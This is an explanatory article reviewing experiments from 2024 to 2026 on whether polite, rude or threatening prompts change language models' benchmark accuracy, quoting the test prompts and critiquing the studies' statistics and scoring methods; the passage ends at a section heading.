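# Does politeness or rudeness toward language models change their performance?

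## How prompt politeness is tested, and the 2024 study in three languages

To test whether the politeness of a prompt (the text a person gives a language model) affects the answer, researchers keep the questions the same and make the wording around them more polite or more rude. They then compare the model's accuracy, which is the share of questions it answers correctly. Most use multiple-choice benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The usual choice is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level. Blind guessing on MMLU yields an accuracy of about 25%.

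Any difference in scores could then have another cause, because scores also shift with changes to the prompt that have nothing to do with politeness. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing the separator between the worked examples in a prompt shifted scores by 30 percentage points. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared four models and found that rewording a question had a much larger effect than chance. Two wordings of the same question produced one right and one wrong answer in up to 16.4% of cases, compared with 0.2% to 4.9% when the researchers repeated the question in the same words.

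Tone is also hard to change by itself. Polite prompts tend to be longer than blunt ones. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, reworded problems from three benchmarks, including MMLU, without changing the correct answers. The eight models they tested lost 19.6% of their correct answers when the rewording kept the length about the same, 28.9% when it made the problem shorter, and 34.7% when it more than doubled the length. Rude prompts often add orders, prohibitions and threats. A clean test of tone would need prompts that have the same length and make the same request, but differ in courtesy.

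### Eight levels of politeness

One of the two most cited experiments on the question comes from Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Respect LLMs?* They noted that people tend to cooperate with polite requests, while rudeness causes aversion and worse responses. They supposed that language models mirror this behavior, so rude prompts would bring less accurate or less complete answers. They also expected the best level of politeness to differ between languages, since English, Chinese and Japanese express respect in different ways.

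The study had three tasks in each language: summarizing texts, answering knowledge questions and detecting stereotypes. The team tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in all three languages, the chat version of Meta's Llama2-70B only in English, ChatGLM3-6B only in Chinese and Swallow-70B only in Japanese. All five models have long since been superseded.

A paper in Japanese by 尹 (Yin), 王 (Wang) and colleagues (2024), *プロンプトの丁寧さと大規模言語モデルの性能の関係検証*, described the knowledge tests in detail eight months before the English workshop paper came out. The English test used up to 100 MMLU questions per subject, 5,700 in all. The Chinese test used 5,200 questions from C-Eval, a similar Chinese benchmark. Japanese had no equivalent, so the team built one, JMMLU. They machine-translated MMLU questions, had translators correct the results, and dropped questions that clashed with Japanese culture or were irrelevant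 to it. Then they added school subjects such as civics and Japanese history. The Japanese test used 5,591 of JMMLU's 7,567 questions.

Native speakers, or people with the same command of the language, wrote eight prompts for each language. A questionnaire given to native speakers then determined the ranking, from level 8 (most polite) to level 1 (rudest). The English level 8 prompt begins with "Could you please answer the question below?" It says the model should "feel free to provide the number of the answer" and need not give reasons. Level 1 begins with "Answer these question you scum bag!" (error in the original), followed by "The only answer you can give is by saying the number of the answer." It ends with the threat "you know what will happen if I see any reasons".

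Level 1 adds an insult and an implied threat, and it forbids the model from giving reasons, which level 8 makes optional. The ban alone could affect scores, because models often do better on multi-step questions when they write out some reasoning first. If a model scores lower at level 1, we cannot tell from this comparison which of the three changes caused it.

The English prompts also contain no insult or threat until level 1, which has both. Level 2 is curt ("You answer the question down below") and, like level 1, forbids the model to give reasons, but it isn't abusive. The Japanese and Chinese prompts have a similar jump between levels 2 and 1. In Japanese, level 2 is a brusque command, and level 1 adds a swear word and a threat. The Chinese level 1 goes further and warns the model that it is dead if it gives any reasons.

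The study also uses only one prompt for each politeness level, which limits all the results below. It compares eight particular wordings in each language, so it can't show whether another equally polite or equally rude wording would have scored the same.

### The scores

The table gives the knowledge-test scores that Yin and colleagues reported at both ends of the scale, at level 2, and at whichever level scored highest. The MMLU and JMMLU scores are percentages. The Chinese scores, from C-Eval, are not percentages and can be compared only with each other. C-Eval's answers are secret and its official scoring tool used only part of the test, so a perfect score is below 100.

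| Test and model | Level 8 (politest) | Best level | Level 2 | Level 1 (rudest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (English), GPT-3.5 | 60.02 | 60.02 (level 8) | 57.14 | 51.93 |
| MMLU, GPT-4 | 75.82 | 79.09 (level 4) | 76.56 | 76.47 |
| MMLU, Llama2-70B | 55.11 | 55.26 (level 7) | 51.28 | 28.44 |
| C-Eval (Chinese), GPT-3.5 | 20.85 | 23.41 (level 5) | 22.52 | 19.57 |
| C-Eval, GPT-4 | 29.73 | 30.60 (level 4) | 30.27 | 29.90 |
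| C-Eval, ChatGLM3-6B | 20.58 | 21.54 (level 6) | 19.35 | 20.67 |
| JMMLU (Japanese), GPT-3.5 | 49.96 | 51.98 (level 2) | 51.98 | 44.80 |
| JMMLU, GPT-4 | 71.98 | 73.63 (level 4) | 73.13 | 71.23 |
| JMMLU, Swallow-70B | 38.23 | 39.30 (level 6) | 38.62 | 33.30 |

In English, Llama2-70B's score fell from 55.11 with the most polite prompt to 28.44 with the rudest, not far above guessing. GPT-3.5 lost about 8 points, and GPT-4 ended slightly higher than it began. Most of the decline came at the last step, where the prompt becomes abusive. That step accounted for 22.84 of the 26.67 points Llama2-70B lost and 5.21 of the 8.09 GPT-3.5 lost. Across the seven levels without abuse, GPT-3.5 stayed within 3 points, while Llama2-70B declined unevenly from about 55 to about 50. The English results are therefore fairly strong evidence that one abusive prompt lowered two models' scores, but much weaker evidence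 about the effect of saying "please".

GPT-4's results are unusual. Its scores ranged from 73.86 to 79.09, a considerable spread on 5,700 questions, where the standard error of a single score is a little under 0.6 points. But the best and worst scores came from adjacent politeness levels, level 4, which begins "Answer the question down below", and level 3, which begins "You are required to answer the question down below". Something in the wording made a 5-point difference, but it probably wasn't politeness, because the politest and rudest prompts both scored in between.

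This row also narrows the disagreement with Dobariya and Kumar (2025, *Mind Your Tone*), who found that very rude prompts produced slightly more accurate answers than very polite ones. In a follow-up, Dobariya and Kumar (2026, *Mind Your Tone*) pointed to the 2024 GPT-4 scores and concluded that the two sets of results were not so far apart.

The Chinese pattern differs from the English one at the polite end of the scale. GPT-3.5 scored lowest at level 1, as in English, but second-lowest at level 8, the politest prompt. It did best at the middle levels, scoring between 23.24 and 23.41 at levels 4 to 7. GPT-4's scores hardly changed. ChatGLM3-6B's scores fell from level 6 to level 2, then recovered at level 1, which includes the death threat. Yin and colleagues attribute the recovery to some nuance of Chinese, but this is a guess.

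In Japanese, all three models scored lowest at level 1, the rudest. Among the other levels, ruder prompts if anything scored higher. GPT-3.5 peaked at level 2, a brusque command, and GPT-4 at level 4, a casual request without honorifics. For both models, the two politest prompts scored lower than the middle of the politeness scale.

Yin and colleagues ran a t-test (a standard check on whether two averages differ by more than chance would allow) on every pair of politeness levels, with the usual threshold of 0.05. Eight levels make 28 pairs for each model in each language. Even if tone had no effect, one or two of every 28 comparisons would be expected to come out as significant, and the researchers mention no correction for this. The large drops at level 1 are too big for this to matter, but it makes the finer rankings less reliable, such as whether level 5 beats level 6 for some model.

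### Wrong answers and refusals

Llama2-70B's score of 28.44 at level 1 on a four-option test could mean that it was guessing at random or that it refused about half the questions, because Yin and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers. If it refused 48% of the questions and answered the rest as accurately as it did at level 8, its score would be 0.52 × 55.11, or about 28.7.

The published scores don't show how close this is to what happened. The appendices to the Japanese paper list the JMMLU subjects and the prompts but give no count of refusals, and the results are reported as one average per model and politeness level. The team's conclusion names both inaccurate answers and refusals as possible effects of extreme rudeness. The difference matters because a user can see a refusal and reword the request. A wrong answer that looks like any other is a worse problem, and only wrong answers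 would show that rudeness makes a model less capable.

The scoring rule was lenient in another respect. HELM, the framework on which the team based their evaluation, scores only the first word piece of a response, so a response that opens with "The answer is" fails. Yin and colleagues instead gave credit if the number of the correct option appeared anywhere in the text. This avoids marking correct answers wrong because of extra words, but a response that discusses options 1 and 3 before choosing 3 gets credit whether the correct answer is 1 or 3. This can happen more often in longer responses, and the polite prompts restrict length less. Part of the polite prompts' advantage could therefore be an artefact of the scoring, though how much is unknown.

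The prompt template and the method of extracting answers can matter more than tone. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports MMLU scores of 75.80% and 21.10% for the same model on the same questions. The two evaluations differed in both of these details but not in tone. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) shows a response from which different extraction rules produce different final answers.

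Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models with 12 differently worded templates and scored the answers both by conventional rules and with a second language model as the judge. For Gemma-2, a Google model, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates on one science benchmark was 0.28 under the conventional rules and 0.005 under the judge. Human annotators largely agreed with the judge.

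This probably does not invalidate the 2024 result. The 2024 study's scoring rule was already loose, so it would seldom have missed a correct answer in an unusual format, which is the error that Hua and colleagues describe. Hua and colleagues also varied the phrasing and layout of their templates but did not include abuse. Thakur and colleagues, who also used a model as the judge, still found many answers that flipped when the wording changed, but they did not check their judge against human ratings.

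### The possible role of fine-tuning

The Llama2-70B in the table is a chat model, and its training may help explain the collapse. A base model has learned only to continue text, using a very large body of human writing. Fine-tuning on example answers and human ratings then turns it into an assistant. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse hostile or harmful requests, and a prompt containing an insult and a threat resembles such a request.

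So fine-tuning could have caused the low score at level 1 by making the model refuse to answer. One way to test this is to give the same eight prompts to the base model. If its accuracy did not fall when the prompt was abusive, fine-tuning would be the likely cause. That result would not be proof, because base models are worse at following instructions, so their scores may depend less on the whole preamble, including the instruction not to give reasons. The table cannot settle the question because it only has scores for the chat version.

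### Refusals in a stereotype test

The study also had a stereotype task. Tests of this kind often work with pairs of sentences, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. The model reacts to each sentence separately, and a difference between the two reactions counts as a sign of bias. A simple index of bias is then a share:

Bias Index = (pairs with different reactions) ÷ (all pairs)

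Refusing to answer rude prompts can lower a model's accuracy on MMLU but improve its bias score. When a model refuses both sentences of a pair, its reactions are the same, so the pair counts as free of bias. If 40 of 100 pairs draw different reactions, the index is 40%. If a rude prompt then makes the model refuse both sentences in 20 of those 40 pairs, the index drops to 20%, although the model has become no fairer. A low index at level 1 therefore can't be interpreted without a count of refusals.

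### Do the models reflect a wish for respect?

Yin and colleagues took their results as a sign that models reflect, at least to some extent, the human desire for respect. The idea is that people respond badly to rudeness, and models pick up this pattern from the human writing they are trained on. The researchers did not claim that models have feelings.

If that were the mechanism, a base model should show the collapse too, since it is trained only on human writing. If the collapse comes from fine-tuning instead, the human ratings could still reflect the same desire, because raters who dislike abuse may reward answers that push back. But the collapse would then reflect someone's view of how an assistant should behave, which supports a narrower claim than the one about human culture at large.

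GPT-4's results don't fit well with the idea that models mirror human manners. Its scores show hardly any trend with politeness in English or Chinese, and only a small dip at level 1 in Japanese. GPT-4 was the strongest of the five models, and there is no obvious reason why a more capable model should mirror human manners less. Yin and colleagues suggested that tone may have less influence on advanced models.

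Of the three languages, Japanese has the most elaborate grammar of respect. Above politeness level 1, GPT-3.5 did better with brusque Japanese commands than with honorifics, the opposite of what would be expected of a model that had absorbed Japanese etiquette.

The team offered a different explanation for some of the exceptions, which may be better. They suggested that very polite prompts did poorly in Chinese because Chinese exam questions are not worded that way, so the wording was unfamiliar to the models. They gave a similar explanation for Swallow-70B, which they said did best at levels 6 and 3, where the phrasing is common in Japanese exams. (Their own table supports this only for level 6; level 3 scored below levels 7, 5 and 2.) On this view, a prompt works well when it resembles the text that usually surrounds such questions, and politeness matters only insofar as it makes the prompt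 more or less like that text. This would also explain why no level was best everywhere. The team did not test this explanation, which would have required several equally polite prompts, some worded like exam questions and some not.

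## The 2025 study that found rude prompts slightly more accurate

The other heavily cited study found the opposite. In October 2025, Om Dobariya and Akhil Kumar of Pennsylvania State University reported that, contrary to their expectations, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 84.8% of their questions correctly when the prompts were very rude and 80.8% when they were very polite.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for developers' access to the original May 2024 version.

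### Fifty questions in five tones

Dobariya and Kumar used ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to generate 50 new multiple-choice questions on subjects such as mathematics, history and science, each with four options. The questions were meant to be moderately to highly difficult, often requiring several steps of reasoning, but the published examples are fairly easy. In one, Jake gives half his money to his brother, spends $5 and has $10 left, and the model has to work out how much he had at first.

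The researchers then made five versions of each of the 50 questions, 250 prompts in all. Four versions began with a phrase that set the tone, and the neutral version had none. The same instruction also came before every question. It told GPT-4o to forget the session so far, continued "Please answer this multiple-choice question", and demanded only the letter of the answer. A script sent each prompt separately and checked the reply against the answer key. The researchers ran the full set of 50 questions ten times in each tone.

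| Tone | Example of a prefix | Accuracy | Average number correct (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very polite | "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" | 80.8% | 40.4 |
| Polite | "Could you please solve this problem:" | 81.4% | 40.7 |
| Neutral | (none) | 82.2% | 41.1 |
| Rude | "If you're not completely clueless, answer this:" | 82.8% | 41.4 |
| Very rude | "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" | 84.8% | 42.4 |

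Most tones had more than one phrasing. The very rude prefixes, for example, also included "Hey gofer, figure this out." This is an improvement on the 2024 study, which had one wording per politeness level. But 50 questions in five versions make 250 prompts, so each question appeared with only one phrasing per tone. With three phrasings spread evenly, each would cover about 17 questions. If GPT-4o did better on a question with the "gofer" prefix, the cause could be the rudeness or how that particular wording affected that question. To separate the two, the researchers would have needed to put every phrasing before every question.

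### What the significance tests measured

Accuracy rose at every step from very polite to very rude. To check whether chance could explain the differences, Dobariya and Kumar compared the tones in pairs with a paired t-test on the scores of the ten runs. For each pair of tones, the test takes the difference between the two scores in every run and computes

t = mean difference ÷ (standard deviation of the differences ÷ √10)

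A large t means the gap is large compared with the variation between runs. Each t corresponds to a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if tone made no difference. The five tones make ten pairs, and eight had p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The researchers did not correct for making ten comparisons. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, would divide the significance threshold by ten and require p-values below 0.005. Dobariya and Kumar did correct for multiple comparisons in their 2026 follow-up, using the slightly less strict Holm method.

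The larger problem, which a correction would not fix, is that the test treats each run as an observation even though all ten runs used the same 50 questions. A single question can therefore produce a significant result. Suppose GPT-4o gives the same answers to 49 questions in every run, whatever the tone, and gets the remaining question right in four of the ten runs with one tone and in none with the other. Each correct answer is worth 2 percentage points, so the difference between the tones is 2 points in four runs and 0 in six. The mean difference is 0.8 points, the standard deviation is 1.03, t is 2.45, and p is about 0.04.

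Something close to this must have happened in the real data. The three smallest gaps between tones were 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8 points, or three, three and four answers out of 500. Only two of the ten pairs missed the threshold, so at least one of these three gaps passed it.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics behind this. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of questions that could have been in it. A score then varies for two reasons. The model may answer the same question differently next time, and a different sample of questions might have been easier or harder. For n questions, each answered K times:

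variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question ÷ K) ÷ n

More runs increase K, which shrinks only the second term. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, ten runs reduce the total variance by 60% compared with one run, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. Reducing it further requires more questions. Miller also warns against treating all the answers as independent, because ten runs of 50 questions yield 500 answers to only 50 different questions.

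Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, describes two models that always give the same answer to the same question. On 100 true-or-false questions, one gets 50 right and the other 52, and the gap would be the same every time the test was rerun. But a model that gets half of such questions right on average will typically score about five higher or lower on a new set of 100, so a gap of two is no evidence that one model is better.

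Repeated runs are still useful because averaging over them removes much of the noise from variation in a model's answers to the same question. When Wang compared large numbers of model pairs, this variation was usually a larger source of noise than the choice of questions. Dobariya and Kumar's ten runs therefore make it fairly credible that GPT-4o did better with the very rude prompts on these 50 questions, but they provide hardly any evidence about whether it would do so on other questions.

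### A question-level test

A question-level test treats each question as one observation. The exact McNemar test is a standard choice when the same questions appear under two conditions. It ignores questions with the same outcome under both and counts how many of the others changed in each direction. If tone had no effect, a changed question would be equally likely to favour politeness or rudeness. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if tone had no effect.

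The gap between very polite and very rude prompts was 4 points, or two questions out of 50. If only two of GPT-4o's answers changed, both from wrong with the very polite prefix to right with the very rude one, the result would be no evidence of an effect. Even if tone made no difference, two changes would go in the same direction half the time (p = 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5). Five changes, all in favour of rudeness, would give p = 0.06. Significance at the 0.05 level would take at least six, a gap of 12 points, with none in favour of politeness (p = 0.03).

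The study's real p-value could be higher or lower than the one in this illustration, which does not reanalyse its data. Over ten runs, the very rude prompts produced 20 more correct answers than the very polite ones, and these need not come from two questions. If ten questions each gained two correct answers under the very rude prompts and the rest did not change, the same coin-toss calculation would give p = 0.002. If seven questions went from always wrong to always right and five went the other way, p would be 0.77. The five averages are compatible with all of these patterns, and only a table of results for each question could show which is closest.

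The common approximation for error bars is also unreliable with so few questions. Miller recommends computing the standard error from the differences on individual questions. For the two-question illustration, this gives a standard error of 2.8 points and a p-value of about 0.15, compared with 0.5 from the exact test. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that such formulas usually produce error bars that are much too small on small benchmarks, and they advise against using them for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

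A study would need to be about ten times larger than this one to reliably detect a 4-point gap. If rudeness changed 7% of answers from wrong to right and 3% from right to wrong, a question-level test would need about 480 questions for an 80% chance of a significant result.

In the follow-up, Dobariya and Kumar used exact McNemar tests for one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Its answers were effectively identical in every run, so the standard deviation between runs was zero and a t-test on runs was impossible. They kept the run-level t-tests for the other three models.

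### The prompts, the answer key and the missing reasoning

Every prompt, even the rudest, began with the same polite instruction, which included the word "please". In the very rude version, an insult followed. The "neutral" prompts were therefore mildly polite, and the experiment compared polite requests with and without added flattery or abuse. It doesn't show how GPT-4o would have responded to a prompt that was rude throughout.

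The prefixes differ in more than politeness. One of the rude ones, "Try to focus and try to answer this question:", is condescending but also tells the model to concentrate, which none of the polite examples does.

The answer key probably has few errors, even though Deep Research generated it along with the questions. When Dobariya and Kumar gave the same questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2026, it agreed with the key at least 97% of the time in every tone. An error would affect the comparison only if GPT-4o's answer to that question changed with the tone, but each of the 50 questions is worth 2 percentage points.

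The ban on explanations matters more. GPT-4o had to answer with a single letter, even on questions that take several steps, so it couldn't work through them in writing. If two options were almost equally likely, a small change in the prompt could change which one it chose. People who use a chatbot for such problems usually let it explain, and the study didn't test that. It also tested only one model.

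Dobariya and Kumar later called the 2025 study preliminary. They noted that accuracy on multiple-choice questions doesn't measure other qualities such as fluency, reasoning and coherence, and that their prefixes cover only some ways of being polite or rude and ignore cultural differences. They do not recommend hostile prompts. They think insulting AI systems could make the systems less pleasant and less accessible to use, and could encourage harmful habits of communication.

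### Comparison with the 2024 study

The two experiments had little in common, though people often contrast them as if they had given opposite answers to the same question.

| | Yin and colleagues (2024) | Dobariya and Kumar (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama2-70B, ChatGLM3-6B, Swallow-70B | GPT-4o |
| Languages | English, Chinese, Japanese | English |
| Questions | 5,200 to 5,700 per language, mostly from existing benchmarks | 50, generated by Deep Research |
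| Tones | Eight levels, one wording each | Five, most with several prefixes |
| Rudest wording | "you scum bag", plus a veiled threat | "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" |
| Scoring | Correct if the right option number appears anywhere in the response | The single letter must match the key |
| Result | Rudest prompt clearly lowered most models' scores; GPT-4 changed little | Very rude prompts scored 4 points above very polite ones |

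Dobariya and Kumar thought that their results might not conflict with those of the 2024 study. They noted that GPT-4 scored similarly on the most polite and the rudest English prompts, and that their own insults were milder than the 2024 study's.

The GPT-4 scores are the better argument. The large accuracy losses reported in 2024 were in other models, so a study of GPT-4o alone could not have contradicted them. The difference in insults could explain why GPT-4o's accuracy didn't fall, but neither argument explains why it rose by 4 points. That rise may not need an explanation if it depends on a few particular questions.

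### Perplexity and prompt length

Dobariya and Kumar doubted that emotion caused the difference. They argued that a polite or rude phrase is just a string of words to a language model, and that its emotional content may not matter. They suggested looking at perplexity and prompt length instead.

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a model. A language model assigns a probability to each word piece, given the pieces before it. For a text of N pieces with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

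perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If every piece has a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4, and if every piece has a probability of one in a hundred, it is 100. Familiar phrases therefore have lower perplexity than odd ones.

The idea comes from Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*. They expanded a small set of handwritten prompts by automatically paraphrasing them and translating them into other languages and back, then compared how well the prompts worked. Over a wide range of tasks, prompts with lower perplexity tended to perform better. Yin and colleagues gave a similar explanation for some of their exceptions, that models do best with wording like that of real exams.

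Perplexity does not obviously explain the 2025 result. "Hey gofer, figure this out" is surely a less common way to introduce a genetics problem than "Please answer the following question:", so it should have higher perplexity and lower accuracy, yet the very rude prompts scored highest. The neutral version, with only the standard instruction before the question, looks most like an ordinary test, but it came third of five. These comparisons rely on guesses about GPT-4o's probabilities, because OpenAI has not released the model's weights and outsiders could only estimate the prompts' perplexity with a different model. The finding of Gonen and colleagues also applies to reasonable prompts related to the task, which may not include insults.

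Prompt length doesn't explain the accuracy differences any better. The published prefixes average 10 words for very polite prompts, 5.5 for polite, 7.7 for rude and 8.3 for very rude, while neutral prompts have no prefix. The very polite prompts were the longest and scored lowest, but the neutral prompts were the shortest and did not score highest, so neither longer nor shorter prompts were consistently more accurate.

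The same two researchers later kept prefix length roughly constant. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) tested seven prefixes of 18 to 25 words, ranging from flattery to threats, on 570 MMLU questions. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed between 87.84% and 89.04%. It was 88.16% with the very rude prefix and 88.47% with the very polite one. The 4-point advantage for rudeness had disappeared, but equal length may not be the reason, because this experiment also used different questions and told the model to reason step by step.

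## Larger tests in 2025 and 2026

### Large effects on single questions

*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared two mild wordings, "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question". It tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each model answered every question 100 times with each wording.

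GPT-4o's success rate differed between the two wordings by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Chance can't explain gaps this large over 100 attempts. The rate differed by 22 points or more on at least ten questions in each direction.

Over the whole set, these gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The researchers counted the questions that a model got right in at least 51, at least 90 or all 100 of its attempts. GPT-4o showed no significant difference between the wordings on any of the three counts. GPT-4o mini showed a significant difference on one. With "Please", the share of questions it got right in at least 51 attempts was 6.6 points higher (p = 0.006). For GPT-4o, the same share was 4 points lower with "Please", which was not significant (p = 0.065). Removing an instruction about the format of the answer had a bigger effect than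 either wording, cutting the share of questions that GPT-4o got right in all 100 attempts by 8.6 points.

These results show how a few questions can skew a small test. If the score on one question changes by 61 points, the average of a 50-question test changes by 1.2 points. Three or four such changes in the same direction would be enough to produce the 4-point gap in the 2025 study.

### Three tones in six subjects

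In *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (December 2025), Cai, Shen and colleagues tested two of that study's prefixes on a larger set of 1,446 MMLU questions in anatomy, astronomy, biology, US history, philosophy and law. Before each question they put the very polite "Would you be so kind" prefix, the "poor creature" insult or nothing. GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Scout answered each version ten times. The team averaged the ten results for each question before comparing tones, so the tests compare results by question, not by individual run.

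Three pairs of tones, six subjects and three models make 54 comparisons. Four were significant at the 0.05 level, and chance alone would produce about three. In three of the four, all in philosophy or law, very rude prompts scored 1.9 to 3.2 points below neutral ones. In the fourth, GPT-4o mini scored 2.1 points lower in philosophy with the very polite prefix than with no prefix. The very rude prefix also lowered that model's philosophy score, which could mean that any extra sentence did some harm.

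Cai and colleagues also pooled the subjects into sciences and humanities, and concluded that tone effects then become negligible. But their best-supported result is in the pooled data. On 1,015 humanities questions, Llama 4 Scout scored 1.94 points lower with the insult than without it (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 3.14). The interval corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002, which passes a Bonferroni correction for the 18 pooled comparisons but not for all 72 in the paper.

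Some of the printed numbers are wrong. The team calculated each interval as the mean difference plus or minus a margin, so the mean should be the midpoint. For GPT-4o mini in anatomy, the paper gives a difference of 1.23 points between very polite and very rude prompts, but the interval is −1.33 to 5.28, whose midpoint is 1.98. The model's other two anatomy differences also add up to 1.98, so 1.23 is probably a misprint. A few other rows have similar errors, but the significant results don't.

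The insult that accompanied GPT-4o's best scores in the 50-question study did not clearly improve scores here. Very rude prompts scored lower in 27 of the 36 subject-level comparisons that involved them and higher in five. The comparisons overlap, so the evidence is weaker than it looks, but it suggests that very rude prompts slightly reduce scores.

### Open-ended answers

Multiple-choice tests leave out most of what people ask chatbots to do. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) collected 22,500 responses to open-ended requests, such as to explain quantum entanglement, from five models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The requests were in English, Hindi and Spanish, and their tone was friendly, deferential, bluntly challenging, condescending or plainly direct.

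Software did all the scoring. The quality score is the average of eight measures, including grammar, readability, toxicity, conciseness and how closely each sentence relates to the next. None of them covers factual accuracy, so a fluent explanation with a serious error could score as well as a correct one.

Mehta and colleagues report that polite prompts raised average quality by up to 11%. The closest figure in their results is a 10.6% difference for Llama 3 in English, which concerns the tone of the earlier conversation, not the prompt. Among the prompts, direct commands had the highest average English score across the five models (0.628), and friendly politeness had the lowest (0.595). In Hindi, deferential prompts had the highest average. In Spanish, all five models scored highest with the blunt challenge. These are differences in style and may not affect whether the answer is useful.

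Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that emotional wording made little difference to GPT-4o mini's factual accuracy. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, they added wording to prompts that expressed joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity. Angry wording lowered accuracy by about 0.1%, and the largest change was a 2.2% gain from encouragement. They ran no significance tests.

### The 50 questions again

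In February 2026, Dobariya and Kumar gave GPT-4o their original 50 questions again, with the same five tones and ten runs for each.

| GPT-4o accuracy (%) | Very polite | Polite | Neutral | Rude | Very rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 study | 80.8 | 81.4 | 82.2 | 82.8 | 84.8 |
| 2026 repeat | 82.2 | 81.8 | 80.4 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

Scores no longer rose steadily with rudeness. Very rude prompts still scored highest, but their lead over very polite ones shrank from 4 percentage points to 0.4, or two answers out of 500. Neutral prompts fell from the middle of the ranking to the bottom.

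Dobariya and Kumar attribute most of the remaining variation to noise, but in their run-level tests both very polite prompts (p = 0.023) and very rude prompts (p = 0.011) beat neutral ones. In 2025, neutral prompts had beaten very polite ones by 1.4 points. A run-level test is supposed to show whether a difference would appear again on the same questions, yet this difference reversed. OpenAI may have changed the model or its default settings in the meantime, or the 2025 differences may have been less reliable than their p-values suggested.

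The researchers also tried three newer models on the 50 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-nano scored above 97% in every tone, which left little room for an effect to show. The researchers inferred that more advanced models may be impervious to tone, but GPT-5-nano was very sensitive to it on harder questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ranged from 84% with neutral prompts to 92% with very rude ones, a difference of four questions. If only those four answers changed, an exact question-level test would give p = 0.125.

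### Seven tones on 570 questions

The main experiment in the 2026 paper used ten questions from each of the 57 MMLU subjects. Dobariya and Kumar added two extreme tones, sycophantic and threatening. One sycophantic prefix was "You are the greatest of inventions humans have ever developed", and one threatening prefix ended "Answer this question, or you will face your death."

| Accuracy (%) | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
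|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 80.8 | 78.1 | 89.8 | 60.5 |
| Very polite | 81.0 | 80.3 | 90.0 | 72.6 |
| Polite | 81.0 | 81.1 | 89.9 | 73.0 |
| Neutral | 81.3 | 82.4 | 89.4 | 70.9 |
| Rude | 81.0 | 79.8 | 90.3 | 72.5 |
| Very rude | 81.2 | 78.0 | 90.0 | 67.0 |
| Threatening | 79.3 | 71.2 | 90.7 | 64.2 |
| Spread (points) | 2.1 | 11.1 | 1.3 | 12.5 |

GPT-4o scored 81.0% with very polite prompts and 81.2% with very rude ones, so the well-known effect from the 2025 study almost disappeared on this larger set. The best tone also depended on the model. Neutral prompts worked best for GPT-4o and GPT-5-nano, polite prompts for Flash Lite, and threats for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored lowest with neutral prompts.

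The large spreads come almost entirely from flattery, insults and threats. Between very polite and merely rude, where most people's prompts probably fall, the spread is 0.3 points for GPT-4o, 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.1 for Flash Lite and 2.6 for GPT-5-nano.

The evidence is strongest for Flash Lite, the only model with question-level tests. It scored 10.4 points lower with flattery, 6.7 lower with threats and 3.9 lower with very rude prefixes than with neutral prompts. All three losses were significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the small gains from polite and rude prefixes were not.

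Under threats, GPT-5-nano answered about 63 fewer of the 570 questions correctly, a drop so large that the lack of a question-level test hardly matters. Even if the threats had changed the outcome of every question, chance would produce such an uneven split between gains and losses less than 1% of the time. The differences for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are less certain. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained only seven or eight questions under threats, which would be significant in a question-level test only if the outcome had changed on about a dozen questions or fewer.

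A threat could also have made GPT-5-nano refuse to answer, as may have happened to Llama2-70B in the 2024 study. The paper doesn't report how many times the model refused, so the drop might not reflect worse reasoning.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Dobariya and Kumar analyzed each of the 57 subjects separately and found a significant tone effect in 39. Accuracy in the most sensitive subjects, including professional law and formal logic, varied by 18 to 23 points. Each subject had only ten questions, so this is a difference of about two questions, and the researchers acknowledge that the sample is too small to generalize from. Accuracy across all subjects varied by only 1.3 points, and this contrast matches Meincke and colleagues' finding that wording changes particular answers in both directions but barely affects the overall score.

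### The routing conjecture

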